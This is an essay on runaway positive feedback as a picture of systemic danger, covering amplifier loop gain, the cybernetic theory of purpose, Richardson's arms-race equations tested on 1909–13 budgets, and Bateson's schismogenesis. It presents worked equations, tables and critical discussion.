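# Runaway positive feedback as the cybernetic picture of systemic danger

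## Feedback, gain and why a loop steadies or runs away

In runaway positive feedback, a change in some quantity repeatedly causes more change in the same direction until something stops it. Between the end of the First World War and the 1970s, several writers in and around cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies, worried about arms races, escalating rivalries, markets and population growth, and found this process behind them all. A machine that steers toward a goal seemed less dangerous to them. The statistician I. J. Good used a similar picture in 1965 when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that he took it from the cyberneticians.

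A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in one quantity comes back to affect that same quantity. If the returning effect counteracts the change, the feedback is negative. The usual example is the household thermostat, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener also used in *Cybernetics* (1948). When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat opens a damper or increases the flow of oil, and when the room gets too warm, it cuts the flow, so the temperature stays roughly at the setting.

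Feedback is positive when the returning effect adds to the change. For example, a microphone too near its own loudspeaker produces a howl. *The Magic of Feedback* (2026), a physicist's post on the blog Do the Math, traces the steps. The microphone picks up a little noise from the speaker, the amplifier sends it back louder, and the microphone picks up the louder noise. This repeats until the amplifier reaches its limit, the voltage of its power supply. "Positive" refers to the sign of the effect and does not mean the effect is good. The sign is harder to see in a loop with many links, and Magoroh Maruyama's 1963 essay on positive feedback gave a rule for working it out.

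### Amplification against damping

The simplest equation for such a loop is

dx/dt = (a − b)x

Here x is the size of a deviation from the resting state, and dx/dt is how fast it is changing. The number a stands for amplification, the rate at which the loop adds to the deviation, and b for damping, the rate at which the deviation fades if nothing feeds it. With the microphone, a depends on the volume knob and the distance to the speaker, and b on how quickly sound dies away in the room. A deviation that starts at size x₀ has, after a time t, the size x₀ multiplied by e^((a − b)t). Starting from 1, with rates per second:

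| a | b | a − b | x after 10 seconds | x after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.000006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.4 | about 163,000 |

The sign of a − b determines whether a deviation grows or shrinks, even when the difference is small. With b at 0.50, the deviation doubles every 69 seconds if a is 0.51 and halves in the same time if a is 0.49. The starting size x₀ doesn't affect the direction, so a cough and a shout either both grow or both die away. Anyone who looks for the cause of a runaway in the event that set it off is therefore likely to find something trivial. The equation also fits populations of living things, which typically grow in proportion to their size. Bolouri points out in *Notes for the Mathematically-Inclined* that the growth is exponential when the loss rate is below the production rate.

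No real quantity grows exponentially forever, because something eventually lowers a or raises b. Suppose amplification weakens as the deviation grows, so that a = 0.5(1 − x/1000), while b stays at 0.3. At the start, a is almost exactly 0.5 and the growth looks like the last row of the table. By the time x reaches 400, a has fallen to 0.3, the same as b, and growth stops. The limit does not reverse the growth that has already happened, so x stays at 400 instead of returning to 1.

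The turn comes earlier than the stop. George Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, defined the sign of a simple loop as the sign of the change in dx/dt when x changes a little. Applied to the example, his test gives 0.2 − 0.001x, which is positive up to x = 200 and negative afterwards. At 200 the deviation is growing by 20 units a second, faster than at any other moment, and the counteracting effect is just about to take over. Somebody who watched only the size of x would pick that moment to despair. (If a rises with x instead of falling, the doubling time itself shrinks; this is hyperbolic growth.)

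Systems differ in whether they reach the limit before the damage occurs. An amplifier saturates and someone turns down the volume, but a population may stop growing because it has eaten its food supply.

### Loop gain in the radio set and on the telephone line

Engineers often count trips round the loop instead of seconds. Harold Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, multiplied the effect of the amplifier by the effect of the return path to find how a voltage changes in "a single journey" round the circuit. This product is the loop gain. Suppose the signal returns in step with itself and the gain is 0.5. A disturbance of 1 returns as 0.5, then as 0.25, and the original and all its returns add up to 2. With a gain of 0.9 they add up to 10, and with 0.99 to 100. With a gain of 1 the sum grows without limit. With 1.1 each return is larger than the one before, and after 50 trips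 the disturbance is about 117 times its original size. In the equation above, the loop gain is a/b, so it exceeds 1 exactly when a is larger than b.

Positive feedback with a gain below 1 magnifies a change and then settles. Do the Math writes that positive feedback leads to runaway, which leaves out this case. Negative feedback can also be unstable, because a regulator that corrects too hard or too late can overshoot by more each time, producing a growing oscillation. The threshold of 1 is itself a simplification. Black at first suspected that an amplifier would become unstable whenever the gain reached 1 with the returning signal in step, but his experiments did not confirm this, and his colleague Harry Nyquist worked out a more general criterion.

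Radio engineers made use of the region just below the threshold. In 1912 Edwin Armstrong, then an undergraduate at Columbia University, conceived the regenerative receiver, named after "regeneration", the engineers' word for positive feedback. Vacuum tubes were expensive, so there was good reason to get as much amplification as possible from each one (Guarnieri, 2017, *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More*). Armstrong described the method in *Some Recent Developments in the Audion Receiver* (1915). A weak signal on the tube's control grid produces a stronger copy in the output circuit, which is powered by a battery. A pair of coils passes some of that output back to the grid, where it reinforces the original signal. When Armstrong did this at both radio and audible frequencies, one ordinary tube amplified weak signals about 100 times.

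Moving the coils close enough together makes the set oscillate on its own, whether or not it is receiving a station. Armstrong worked out why the oscillation does not grow forever. It builds up a charge that reduces the current through the tube, and the growth stops when the charge leaks away as fast as it arrives. He also used the tube beyond the threshold of oscillation, as a generator and as a more sensitive receiver for continuous waves.

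Positive feedback in radio sets could be a nuisance for ordinary listeners. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* (1922) compared the electrons in a regenerative set to something lifting itself by its own bootstraps, and advised amateurs to turn up the feedback to just short of howling. Beyond that point, the output rises to the tube's limit whatever the strength of the incoming signal, so it no longer carries the speech or music. The aerial also transmits the oscillation, which makes neighbours' sets squeal. Positive feedback still played an important part in radio for two or three decades, according to *The history of positive feedback* (Tucker, 1972).

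Positive feedback was less useful to telephone engineers. A long line needs amplifiers to make up for its losses, and a two-way line gives their output a path back to their input. If the gain exceeds the loss, the line "sings", or oscillates by itself. Harold Black, who joined the telephone business in 1921, recalled in an interview, ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, that engineers wanted a "singing margin" of 15 decibels or more below the danger point. A four-channel system for President Woodrow Wilson had too little margin, which caused serious distortion, so a loop can evidently cause trouble well before it runs away.

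Black's own solution, which came to him on a ferry to work in August 1927, was to reverse the feedback. He built an amplifier with 10,000 times more power gain than the job required and fed the output back to cancel the excess, giving up gain to get rid of variation. When he raised the supply voltage on the tubes from 240 to 260 volts, the gain changed by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional amplifier of similar size. Seventy such amplifiers in a row worked well in a field trial at Morristown, New Jersey. Armstrong, by contrast, had accepted the risk of instability to get more gain. Engineers knew both trade-offs thoroughly by the time anyone spoke of cybernetics.

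### Purpose as steering by error

In 1947 Wiener and the group around him coined the word "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, for the theory of control and communication in machines and living tissue. The word "governor", the device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, comes from the same Greek root by way of Latin. The field drew in mathematicians, physiologists and builders of early computers. From 1946 the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored a series of ten conferences, which, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, also brought in psychologists, anthropologists and social scientists. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later wrote that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown that negative feedback applied to regulation and goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". Applying an idea from amplifier design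 to human societies is a large extension, and the warnings about arms races and markets depend on it.

The founding text is a short wartime essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits the project with turning Wiener's attention to systems that act to close the gap between a present state and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set out to define purpose in terms that would cover both machines and animals. Their essay considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, not its inner construction. It defines behaviour as purposeful when one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and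 a goal as "a final condition" in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly running is not directed toward any final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then distinguished two kinds of feedback. Positive feedback "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them". In negative feedback, the margin of error, which is the distance between the object and its goal at a given moment, controls what the object does next. They proposed that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. One of their own examples fits this a little awkwardly, because they class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful even though it is too fast to be corrected on the way. They made a firmer claim about "teleological" behaviour, a word they reserved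 for action under the continuing control of the error. Philosophers had distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. On the new account the cause is in the present, because the torpedo turns in response to its current error.

The essay contains no argument about safety, but one follows from it in a few lines. Call the error e, and let the system's corrective effort be proportional to it, with k as the strength of the response. Then

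de/dt = −ke

which is the earlier equation with the error in place of x, no amplification, and k as the damping. The error can only decay. If a room is 10 degrees too cold and its heating closes the gap at a rate of 10 percent a minute, the error is 3.7 degrees after ten minutes and half a degree after thirty, and the corrective effort falls in the same proportion. At the goal it is zero. More power does not change this. A stronger response, so long as it does not overshoot, merely gets the system to its goal sooner, and it stops sooner. Compare the howling microphone, where each increase in the sound is the reason for the next. It is easy to see why a person with both pictures in mind would worry about the microphone.

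However, the argument shows only that the effort of steering is limited, not the harm that the goal involves. The torpedo's corrections shrink to nothing as it lines up on the ship, but it can still kill the crew.

It also assumes that the goal is a set point, a definite value that the system can reach. If a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in January with the windows open, the furnace runs flat out for as long as the fuel lasts. If the goal is "as warm as possible", no temperature brings the error to zero. The target can also move. If a system always aims at 10 percent more than it has, its error is 0.1x, and the same rule of effort in proportion to error gives dx/dt = 0.1kx, which is exponential growth. The system runs away even though every step is a correction toward a goal. The essay of 1943 leaves such cases out because it defines a goal as a final condition. The reassurance therefore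 comes from the definition, and whether the goals that people pursue, or build into machines, fit that definition has to be checked case by case.

None of this shows where these writers thought danger came from. A writer could accept the 1943 theory of purpose and still fear a machine with the wrong set point, or could understand the mathematics of runaway and think runaway mostly a good thing.

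## Richardson's equations for an arms race, 1919 to 1951

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker, published a mathematical account of war in 1919, 28 years before Wiener's group coined the word "cybernetics". He was not part of that group, mostly worked alone, and took his methods from the physics of weather. Later readers such as the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used his equations, linked his work to cybernetics. (George Richardson, who wrote on loop polarity in 1984, is a different person.)

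Richardson's pacifism shaped his career, as Watson (2026) recounts in *Lewis Fry Richardson*. Early in the First World War he ran a unit of the Meteorological Office, where he dodged requests to locate guns from tremors in the ground. The Office would not release him for ambulance work, so he resigned in 1917 to do it. In France he also worked on a method of forecasting the weather by arithmetic and a set of equations for the causes of war. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, reports that he sent the weather manuscript to the rear for safety during the battle of Champagne, and that it turned up months later under a heap of coal. The work on war became *The Mathematical Psychology of War* (1919).

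Richardson rejoined the Meteorological Office after the war and resigned again in 1920, when the Air Ministry took it over. For some years he studied psychology instead, perhaps because such a terrible war seemed unlikely to happen again. The politics of the 1930s brought him back to the study of war, first in letters to *Nature* and then in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939), a 91-page monograph. In 1940 he retired early from Paisley Technical College to study war full time, turning down a chair in meteorology. *Arms and Insecurity*, one of his two books on war, found no publisher in his lifetime. He issued it himself on microfilm, and it came out in print in 1960 with a subsidy, as Körner (2014) notes in *Richardson on war*.

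### Fear, cost and grievance

Take two nations whose levels of armament are x and y. Richardson's equations for how fast each level changes are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The term ky represents fear. Richardson called k the "defence coefficient", and it measures how strongly the first nation responds to the arms of the second. If k is 0.3 a year, every £100 million of arms on the other side pushes the first nation to raise its own level by £30 million a year. The term αx represents cost, since the more a nation already spends, the more its people object to spending further. The constant g represents grievances and ambitions that would exist even if nobody had any weapons. For the second nation, the corresponding coefficients are l and β, and the corresponding constant is h. The fear and cost coefficients are always positive, but g and h can have either sign, and a negative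 value means the nation is content with its treaties and borders.

If both nations scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, then dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, both positive, and they start rearming immediately. If only the second nation disarms, the fear term lx pushes it to rearm for as long as its neighbour has weapons, unless its contentment outweighs the fear. Arms stay at zero only if they start there and both nations' grievances are also zero. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's name for this condition, "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction".

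Whether a race settles or runs away depends on the loop gain. Suppose the second nation holds its arms fixed. The first nation's level then settles where fear and grievance balance cost, at x = (ky + g)/α, so one extra unit of y eventually produces k/α extra units of x. By the same reasoning one extra unit of x produces l/β extra units of y. After a full trip round the loop, one unit has become kl/(αβ) units. This is below 1, and the race settles, when

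αβ > kl

The usual proof starts from the balance point, the pair of levels at which neither side changes:

x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl), y₀ = (lg + αh)/(αβ − kl)

If X and Y are the distances from this point, the grievance terms cancel and the equations become dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. For solutions proportional to e^(λt), λ must satisfy λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, with sum −(α + β) and product αβ − kl. Both are therefore negative when αβ exceeds kl, and every deviation dies away, but if kl is larger, one root is positive and a deviation grows.

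The table gives one case of each kind. Both nations start with no arms, and g and h are £10 million a year per year. The entries show each nation's spending in millions of pounds.

| Year | k = l = 0.2, α = β = 0.3 | k = l = 0.3, α = β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 65 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 50 | 99 | about 14,700 |

The loop gain is 0.44 in the middle column and 2.25 in the right-hand column. An observer could hardly tell the two pairs apart after a year, and even after five years the second might seem only somewhat more nervous than the first.

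Doubling the grievances of the stable pair moves its balance point from 100 to 200, but the pair remains stable and takes just as long to approach it. For the runaway pair, the formula gives a balance point of minus 100, so two nations with no arms are already above it and move further away.

If both nations in the runaway pair are contented instead, with g and h at minus 10, the balance point moves to plus 100 and is still unstable. If each nation starts at exactly 100, both stay there. If each starts at 101, they reach 248 after fifty years and keep going, although neither has any grievance against the other. If each starts at 99, they disarm completely in about 46 years. Grievances therefore don't affect whether the balance is stable, but in an unstable pair they help determine which side of it the nations are on, and so whether they race or disarm. Richardson thought that people often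 mistook defensiveness (k and l) for aggressive intentions (g and h). A government can't easily tell the two apart from across a border, and in these equations they need different remedies, because settling a grievance doesn't change k.

A negative level of arms needs interpretation. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, Richardson (1938) changed the meaning of x from preparedness for war to "threats minus co-operation", where co-operation includes trade, travel and correspondence. A negative x then describes nations that co-operate more than they threaten. The change is sensible, but it gave him an adjustable baseline, which matters for his test against real budgets.

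Richardson considered rivalry as well as fear. If a nation responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, ky becomes K(y − x), and L plays the same role for the other side. The stability condition is then (α + K)(β + L) > KL, which always holds. Each side steers toward the other's level, treating the gap as an error to correct, while the cost of arms pulls both levels down. Richardson had no doubt that rivalry had some effect, but he rejected this version as an adequate description because arms races do occur. The model allows races again if each side seeks superiority instead of parity. For example, if each wants 10 percent more than the other has, their arms levels run away whenever cost is less than a tenth as strong as rivalry.

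Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, also points out that three countries can form an unstable group even if each pair would be stable by itself. In the middle column of the table, each nation reacts to its one rival with strength 0.2 against a cost of 0.3. If a third nation of the same kind, hostile to both, is added, each nation reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 0.4. All three arms levels then grow at 0.1 a year, although no nation has become more fearful or aggressive.

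Governments also react late, because intelligence, budgets and factories take time. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) let both fear and cost depend on arms levels at an earlier time. They proved that a pair with αβ greater than kl becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold, which is a third of the value Hill had calculated earlier. If the two nations have equal coefficients, the threshold is π/(2(α + k)), or about 3.1 years for the stable pair in the table. Past that point the two sides overshoot in turn, by more each time, like a regulator that corrects too late. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is then impossible even if both sides want it. This seems too strong for a result about small deviations from a balance point, but the theorem does show that a pair can pass Richardson's own test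 and still be unstable.

### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested the theory on the arms race before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and took their defence budgets in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
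| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

Because the alliances were of roughly similar size, he assumed that both had the same fear coefficient k and the same cost coefficient α. He also assumed that co-operation between them, which he measured by trade, stayed constant. If one adds the two equations under these assumptions, the yearly increase in total spending becomes

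(k − α) × (total spending − a constant)

A graph of the increase against the total should therefore be a straight line with a slope of k − α. It should cross zero at the level where total spending would stay constant.

The five totals give four increases: 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3. Richardson plotted each increase against the average of the totals on either side of it (202, 209.85, 226.8 and 263.85). The best straight line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and passes within £1 million of every point. It crosses zero near £195 million; Richardson's own figure was £194 million. He first showed the diagram in 1938, at a meeting of the British Association in Cambridge. He later wrote that he had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Tipping Point*, 2016).

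On this account, the runaway quantity was the excess of spending over £195 million. That excess was about £4 million in 1909, then 10, 20, 44 and 94 million, so it slightly more than doubled every year. Total spending rose by only 45 percent over the same period. Richardson interpreted the £194 million as the military spending that good will between the alliances could offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million, and the surplus of £5 million was enough to start the race.

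But the line rests on only four points, and a straight line has two adjustable numbers. Almost any spending that accelerates smoothly for four years will look fairly straight on this kind of graph. The crossing at £194 million is an extrapolation, since it lies below every total in the data. It doesn't distinguish good will from grievance, because the constant in the formula combines the two, and a great deal of co-operation with serious grievances would give the same crossing as little co-operation with none. The assumption of constant trade is also doubtful, since trade between the two blocs was growing in those years.

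Adding the two alliances' budgets together also hides how poorly the simplified model fits the gap between them, even though it fits the total very well. Under Richardson's assumptions, the gap should move toward a fixed value, and more slowly each year. The actual gap was 31.4 in 1909 and then 34.0, 40.7, 51.3 and 44.4, so it widened faster each year for three years and then shrank.

Much of the trouble comes from Germany, which spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909 and then added £27 million in one year. A defender of Richardson could reasonably argue that this may have been a late reaction to French and Russian spending, since a delay of about two years would not be strange for a large state. But the symmetric model contains no delay, and five years of data are too few to estimate one.

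### Does each side react to the other?

Suppose neither alliance responded to the other's spending, and each one's spending led to more spending at home, through arms manufacturers, admirals and ministries with budgets to defend. Then k is zero and α is −0.73. The equation for the total depends only on k − α, so the equation and the straight line stay the same. The line therefore fits an arms race and two separate military build-ups equally well.

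Smith calls this an identification problem, and adds that both sides might have been responding to a third country. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas went further, arguing that research on the history of weapons systems made the idea of action and reaction "highly dubious, if not completely false". Self-stimulation is still a positive-feedback loop, but within one country. The danger would then lie in domestic politics, and a treaty that reassured the neighbours might do little to reduce it.

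Some governments did react openly to their rivals, which supports Richardson's side of the argument. Smith gives the example of Britain, whose policy before 1914 was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, but Britain's budget is not among the four in the test. Domestic pressure and foreign threat can also work together, since an admiral who wants more ships will normally cite a rival's fleet.

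Telling the explanations apart requires knowing whether one country's spending helps predict the other's, after accounting for the other's own past spending. Majeski and Jones tested this in *Arms Race Modeling* (1981) on twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. In most of the twelve, the two countries' spending was independent. This is a more serious problem for Richardson than a bad fit would be, because his equations describe how each country's spending responds to the other's. Smith, summarizing the wider literature, also finds little evidence from spending over time for stable equations of the Richardson type. India and Pakistan looked like a good case between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries went nuclear.

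One objection to these tests is that they examine several assumptions at once. A researcher has to choose between spending and numbers of weapons, pick an exchange rate, decide how many years a reaction takes, and assume that the coefficients stay the same for decades. If the test fails, any of these choices could be at fault. Smith accepts this but notes that the same freedom lets a researcher keep adjusting until the data agree with what they already believed. The meaning of α is also uncertain, because the equation is the same whether α represents Richardson's fatigue, the speed at which a country approaches some desired level of arms, or the inertia of a bureaucracy.

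In *A critique of the Richardson equations* (2016), Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues applied the model to more detailed data, from a database of news events covering the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea of 1998 to 2000. They found that the data did not support one of the model's important predictions. They also suggested an alternative in which each side reacts to increases in the other's hostility instead of to its level. In that version, hostility settles if both sides answer each increase with a smaller one. It can also settle when one side is aggressive, if the other is restrained enough.

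Richardson's cost term grows only in proportion to arms, so once fear outweighs cost, it continues to do so however high spending rises. A real government would run short of money, and objections to further spending presumably become much stronger well before that. Critics from William Caspary in 1967 onward have argued that Richardson underestimated this damping and so made arms races look more explosive than they are. Richardson may have partly agreed, since he described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think" and wrote in the hope that they would.

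### From an arms race to a war

The equations include no decision to fight. In the unstable case x and y rise without limit, and Richardson took this to mean war. The mathematician Piaggio objected that an infinite cost of armaments would more naturally mean bankruptcy. Richardson answered that no state was known to have gone bankrupt from an arms race, and that mutual threats strain diplomacy so much that the outbreak of war comes as a relief. Beckmann and colleagues instead propose that beyond some level of escalation a conflict changes its nature and open fighting begins. But the model doesn't specify that level, so it can't forecast when a war will start.

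The belief that arms races end in war was common among people who had been involved in one. In early 1914 the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that excessive spending on armaments "must lead to a catastrophe" and saw very little to be done about it, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*. Richardson cited Grey's later view that great armaments lead inevitably to war. To that extent, his equations put into mathematics what a fair number of politicians already thought.

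Richardson's own evidence on the danger of arms races was mixed. Historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars he examined from 1820 to 1929. He suspected that they had missed some, since they rarely looked at spending figures, and even more rarely at whether the growth in spending was speeding up, which he considered the mark of a dangerous race. He also compared 15 countries in the First World War and found no significant association between their earlier spending and their later suffering. That test covered only the three years before the war, which is too short a period to show much about acceleration.

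The dispute became heated in 1979, when Michael Wallace argued that arms races were very likely to end in war. Critics objected to how he had selected his cases and could not reproduce his result. Later studies improved on this work by including wars without arms races and arms races without wars, but Gleditsch finds no clear consensus. Many researchers accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether the arms help cause the war or are only a sign that both governments already expect one. The second possibility is hard to rule out because a state that expects a war will arm for it, so the spending comes first in either case. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to treat an accelerating arms race as a warning sign, but premature to treat it as a cause of war.

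Richardson returned to the outcome of arms races near the end of his life, in a short letter to *Nature*, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951). He wrote that there had been only three great arms races. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. Three cases are too few for statistics, so he looked at motives instead, while warning that treating nations as deterministic was a "caricature". Governments build weapons partly to overawe their enemies, and this sometimes works, so he used a version of his equations from 1939 that included "submissiveness" as well as fear, cost and grievance.

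One simple way to express submission is to multiply the fear term ky by 1 − σ(y − x), where σ measures submissiveness. A nation that falls behind then reacts less strongly, and one that is ahead reacts more strongly. If both sides have the same coefficients, these effects don't cancel, because the weaker side's restraint applies to its fear of a large arsenal, while the stronger side's boldness applies to its fear of a small one. Total spending therefore grows more slowly the wider the gap. Submission doesn't slow the race between equal rivals, because neither is behind, which counts against the hope that a balance of power will calm an arms race.

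The third race ended without a war between its two main parties when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so the answer to Richardson's question is yes in at least one case. People still argue about how much the cost of the race contributed to the Soviet collapse, and neither his fatigue term nor his submissiveness term describes a competitor disappearing.

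## Bateson's schismogenesis, 1935 to 1958

Richardson could test his equations because governments publish budgets. In the same years, the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson was studying escalation in behaviour that nobody keeps accounts of, such as boasting, bullying and deference. He set out the idea in a 1935 article, *Culture Contact and Schismogenesis*, four years before Richardson published the monograph that Bateson later borrowed from. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972) reprints the article with a later essay on Bali.

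Bateson wrote the article in response to a memorandum from three American anthropologists on how cultures change when they meet. He thought that contacts between very different peoples were too violent to learn much from, just as nobody would study gravity by watching houses collapse in an earthquake. He suggested looking at groups that have long lived side by side, such as men and women, or aristocrats and commoners. He wanted to know why their differences persist without breaking up the community.

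### Boasting and submission on the Sepik

Bateson's main case was the Iatmul, a people on the Sepik river in New Guinea, whom he began to study in 1929, according to the Institute for Intercultural Studies. *Naven* (Bateson, 1936) is named after one of their ceremonies, in which a man honours his sister's child for some achievement by dressing as a woman and playing the fool. Bateson defined schismogenesis as "differentiation in the norms of individual behaviour resulting from cumulative interaction". A's behaviour changes B's, B's new behaviour affects A in turn, and both go further than either would have alone. This is positive feedback between people, although he did not yet have the term.

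In symmetrical schismogenesis, both sides do the same thing. If one group boasts and the other boasts in reply, each pushes the other to boast more. The Iatmul example comes from initiation, when the men of two rival moieties (halves of the community) bullied the boys, and each moiety's harshness spurred the other to further brutality.

In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides do different things that fit together. One person's submission prompts another to be more domineering, which leads to still more submission. Among the Iatmul, the men's spectacular performances drew the women together as an audience, and the women's admiration encouraged the men to perform.

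Bateson called his New Guinea facts "very meagre". Only one detail suggested to him that the wider contrast in character between the sexes grew in this way. When a widow sang dirges, the men responded with a harsh caricature of her. He didn't know how the widow reacted, so his evidence covered only half of the feedback loop.

Whether a loop exists depends on what people take an act to mean. If A gives B a present, they may see it as a triumph for A, and B may try to outdo it. They may instead see it as friendliness, and then repeated giving brings them closer. An observer who recorded only the presents could not tell whether the feedback was positive or negative.

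Bateson expected to find the process far beyond New Guinea. For example, a jealous husband voices his suspicions, his faithful wife humours or contradicts him, and either reply makes his jealousy worse. In politics, Bateson classed international rivalry as symmetrical and class war as complementary, and he thought that a dictator's officials drove him toward megalomania by responding to it. In 1935 he described the nations of Europe as "ready to fly at each other's throats". He suggested observing how far politicians react to their opponents' reactions and how far they react to the conditions they are supposed to be improving.

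Bateson had no complete record of any case, so he could only guess at the usual course. At first the arrangement suits both sides. As each specialises, hostility and envy grow, until each side acts mainly out of distaste for the other. Other things being equal, he expected the specialisation to follow an exponential curve. A belief that the outcome is bound to be tragic might speed it up.

### Squires, cricket and common enemies

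Bateson remarked that, on this description, no marriage should ever succeed. He therefore listed factors that might restrain the process, again drawing on general knowledge of human behaviour and not on collected cases.

Iatmul culture itself set some of the limits on schismogenesis. The Iatmul admired violent men, but if a man went too far, his wives ran away, his brothers-in-law turned against him and he lived under the threat of sorcery. People still resented a man named Malenembuk, dead for about four generations, because when he stood at the prow of the war canoe he killed everyone and left nobody for the others to kill.

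Other restraints come from mixing the two kinds of relationship. An English squire and his villagers are in a mostly complementary relationship, but playing in the village cricket match once a year may ease the strain far more than the short time spent would suggest. In a marriage strained by dominance and submission, an illness can replace these with nursing and dependence, and bring instant relief. Two groups may also become dependent on each other, as when one always sells sago and the other always sells fish.

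A common enemy can unite two rivals, and Bateson thought that head-hunting raids had probably done this for the Iatmul. But the relationship with the enemy is itself schismogenic and may be harder to control. He also considered whether politicians might notice the process and cooperate to stop it, but in 1935 he thought this unlikely because anthropologists and social psychologists lacked the prestige to advise them.

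Bateson had explained how a society might happen to be stable, but not why so many societies are. There is no particular reason for most of the restraints above to be present when a rivalry escalates. The squire, for example, does not play more cricket because his villagers have become more resentful. Only the limits of tolerance and mutual dependence clearly strengthen as the process goes on.

### What the equations do

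In *Bali: The Value System of a Steady State* (1949), Bateson recalled making "a considerable advance" in 1939, when he tried to restate the theory using Richardson's equations. He took the equations for rivalry as a first approximation to symmetrical schismogenesis. In them, A's effort is proportional to B's lead, (B − A). For complementary relationships he reversed the term to (A − B), so that whoever is ahead pushes further ahead and the other falls further back.

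Suppose that A and B measure how assertive each side is, and that both respond with the same strength k. Rivalry then gives

dA/dt = k(B − A), dB/dt = k(A − B)

Adding the two equations cancels their right-hand sides, so the total never changes. Subtracting them shows that the gap between the sides changes at a rate of −2k times the gap, so it shrinks exponentially. The two sides meet at their starting average and stop. If the side in front refuses to come down, the other catches up and the contest still ends. Rivalry in this form is negative feedback, so it cannot produce the endless boasting Bateson wanted it to describe.

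Endless growth requires somebody to want a lead. If each side wants to be ahead by m, the equations become

dA/dt = k(B + m − A), dB/dt = k(A + m − B)

The gap still closes, but both sides now climb by km per unit of time. They also climb, half as fast, if only one side wants a lead and the other insists on equality. If one side wants to lead by m and the other is content to be m behind, the levels settle.

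For the complementary form, the signs change:

dA/dt = k(A − B), dB/dt = k(B − A)

The total is again constant, but the gap now grows in proportion to e^(2kt). In the table, k is 0.1 a month and the two sides start at 11 and 9.

| Month | Rivalry | Rivalry, each wanting a lead of 2 | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 and 9 | 11 and 9 | 11 and 9 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 9.9 | 12.1 and 11.9 | 17.4 and 2.6 |
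| 20 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 14.0 and 14.0 | 64.6 and −44.6 |
| 30 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 16.0 and 16.0 | 413 and −393 |

The third column climbs steadily rather than exponentially. If each side wants to be 20 percent ahead instead of 2 units ahead, growth is exponential, and after 100 months both sides are at about 74 instead of 30.

Richardson's rivalry equations of 1939, which also include cost and grievances, never run away either. The grievance constant g acts like a fixed desire for a lead, pushing both sides up until cost stops them. Two equal nations stop at the level g/α, where α is the cost coefficient, whatever the strength of the rivalry. Bateson's verbal account of 1936, in which boasting provokes boasting, fits Richardson's equations for fear much better, because in those equations each side reacts to the other's level and not to the gap between them.

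In the complementary form, a negative value of B can represent submission. Bateson saw this as an advantage because it makes dominance and submission opposite ends of one scale. He also wanted "a sharp and discontinuous reversal of sign", but A − B passes smoothly through zero. The outcome does change abruptly, since two people who start exactly equal stay equal, while the slightest initial difference decides who will dominate. This suits a marriage between equals better than the relationship between squire and villager, where custom has already assigned the roles.

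The equations also apply to the cricket match. If a relationship contains both terms, with strength c for the complementary one and r for rivalry, the gap changes at the rate 2(c − r). Some rivalry therefore slows a growing inequality, as Bateson had observed. But it reverses the growth only if r is larger than c, and the equations don't support the idea that a small amount of rivalry has a large effect. Adding the complementary term to a race in which both sides are climbing doesn't slow the race, because that term leaves the total unchanged.

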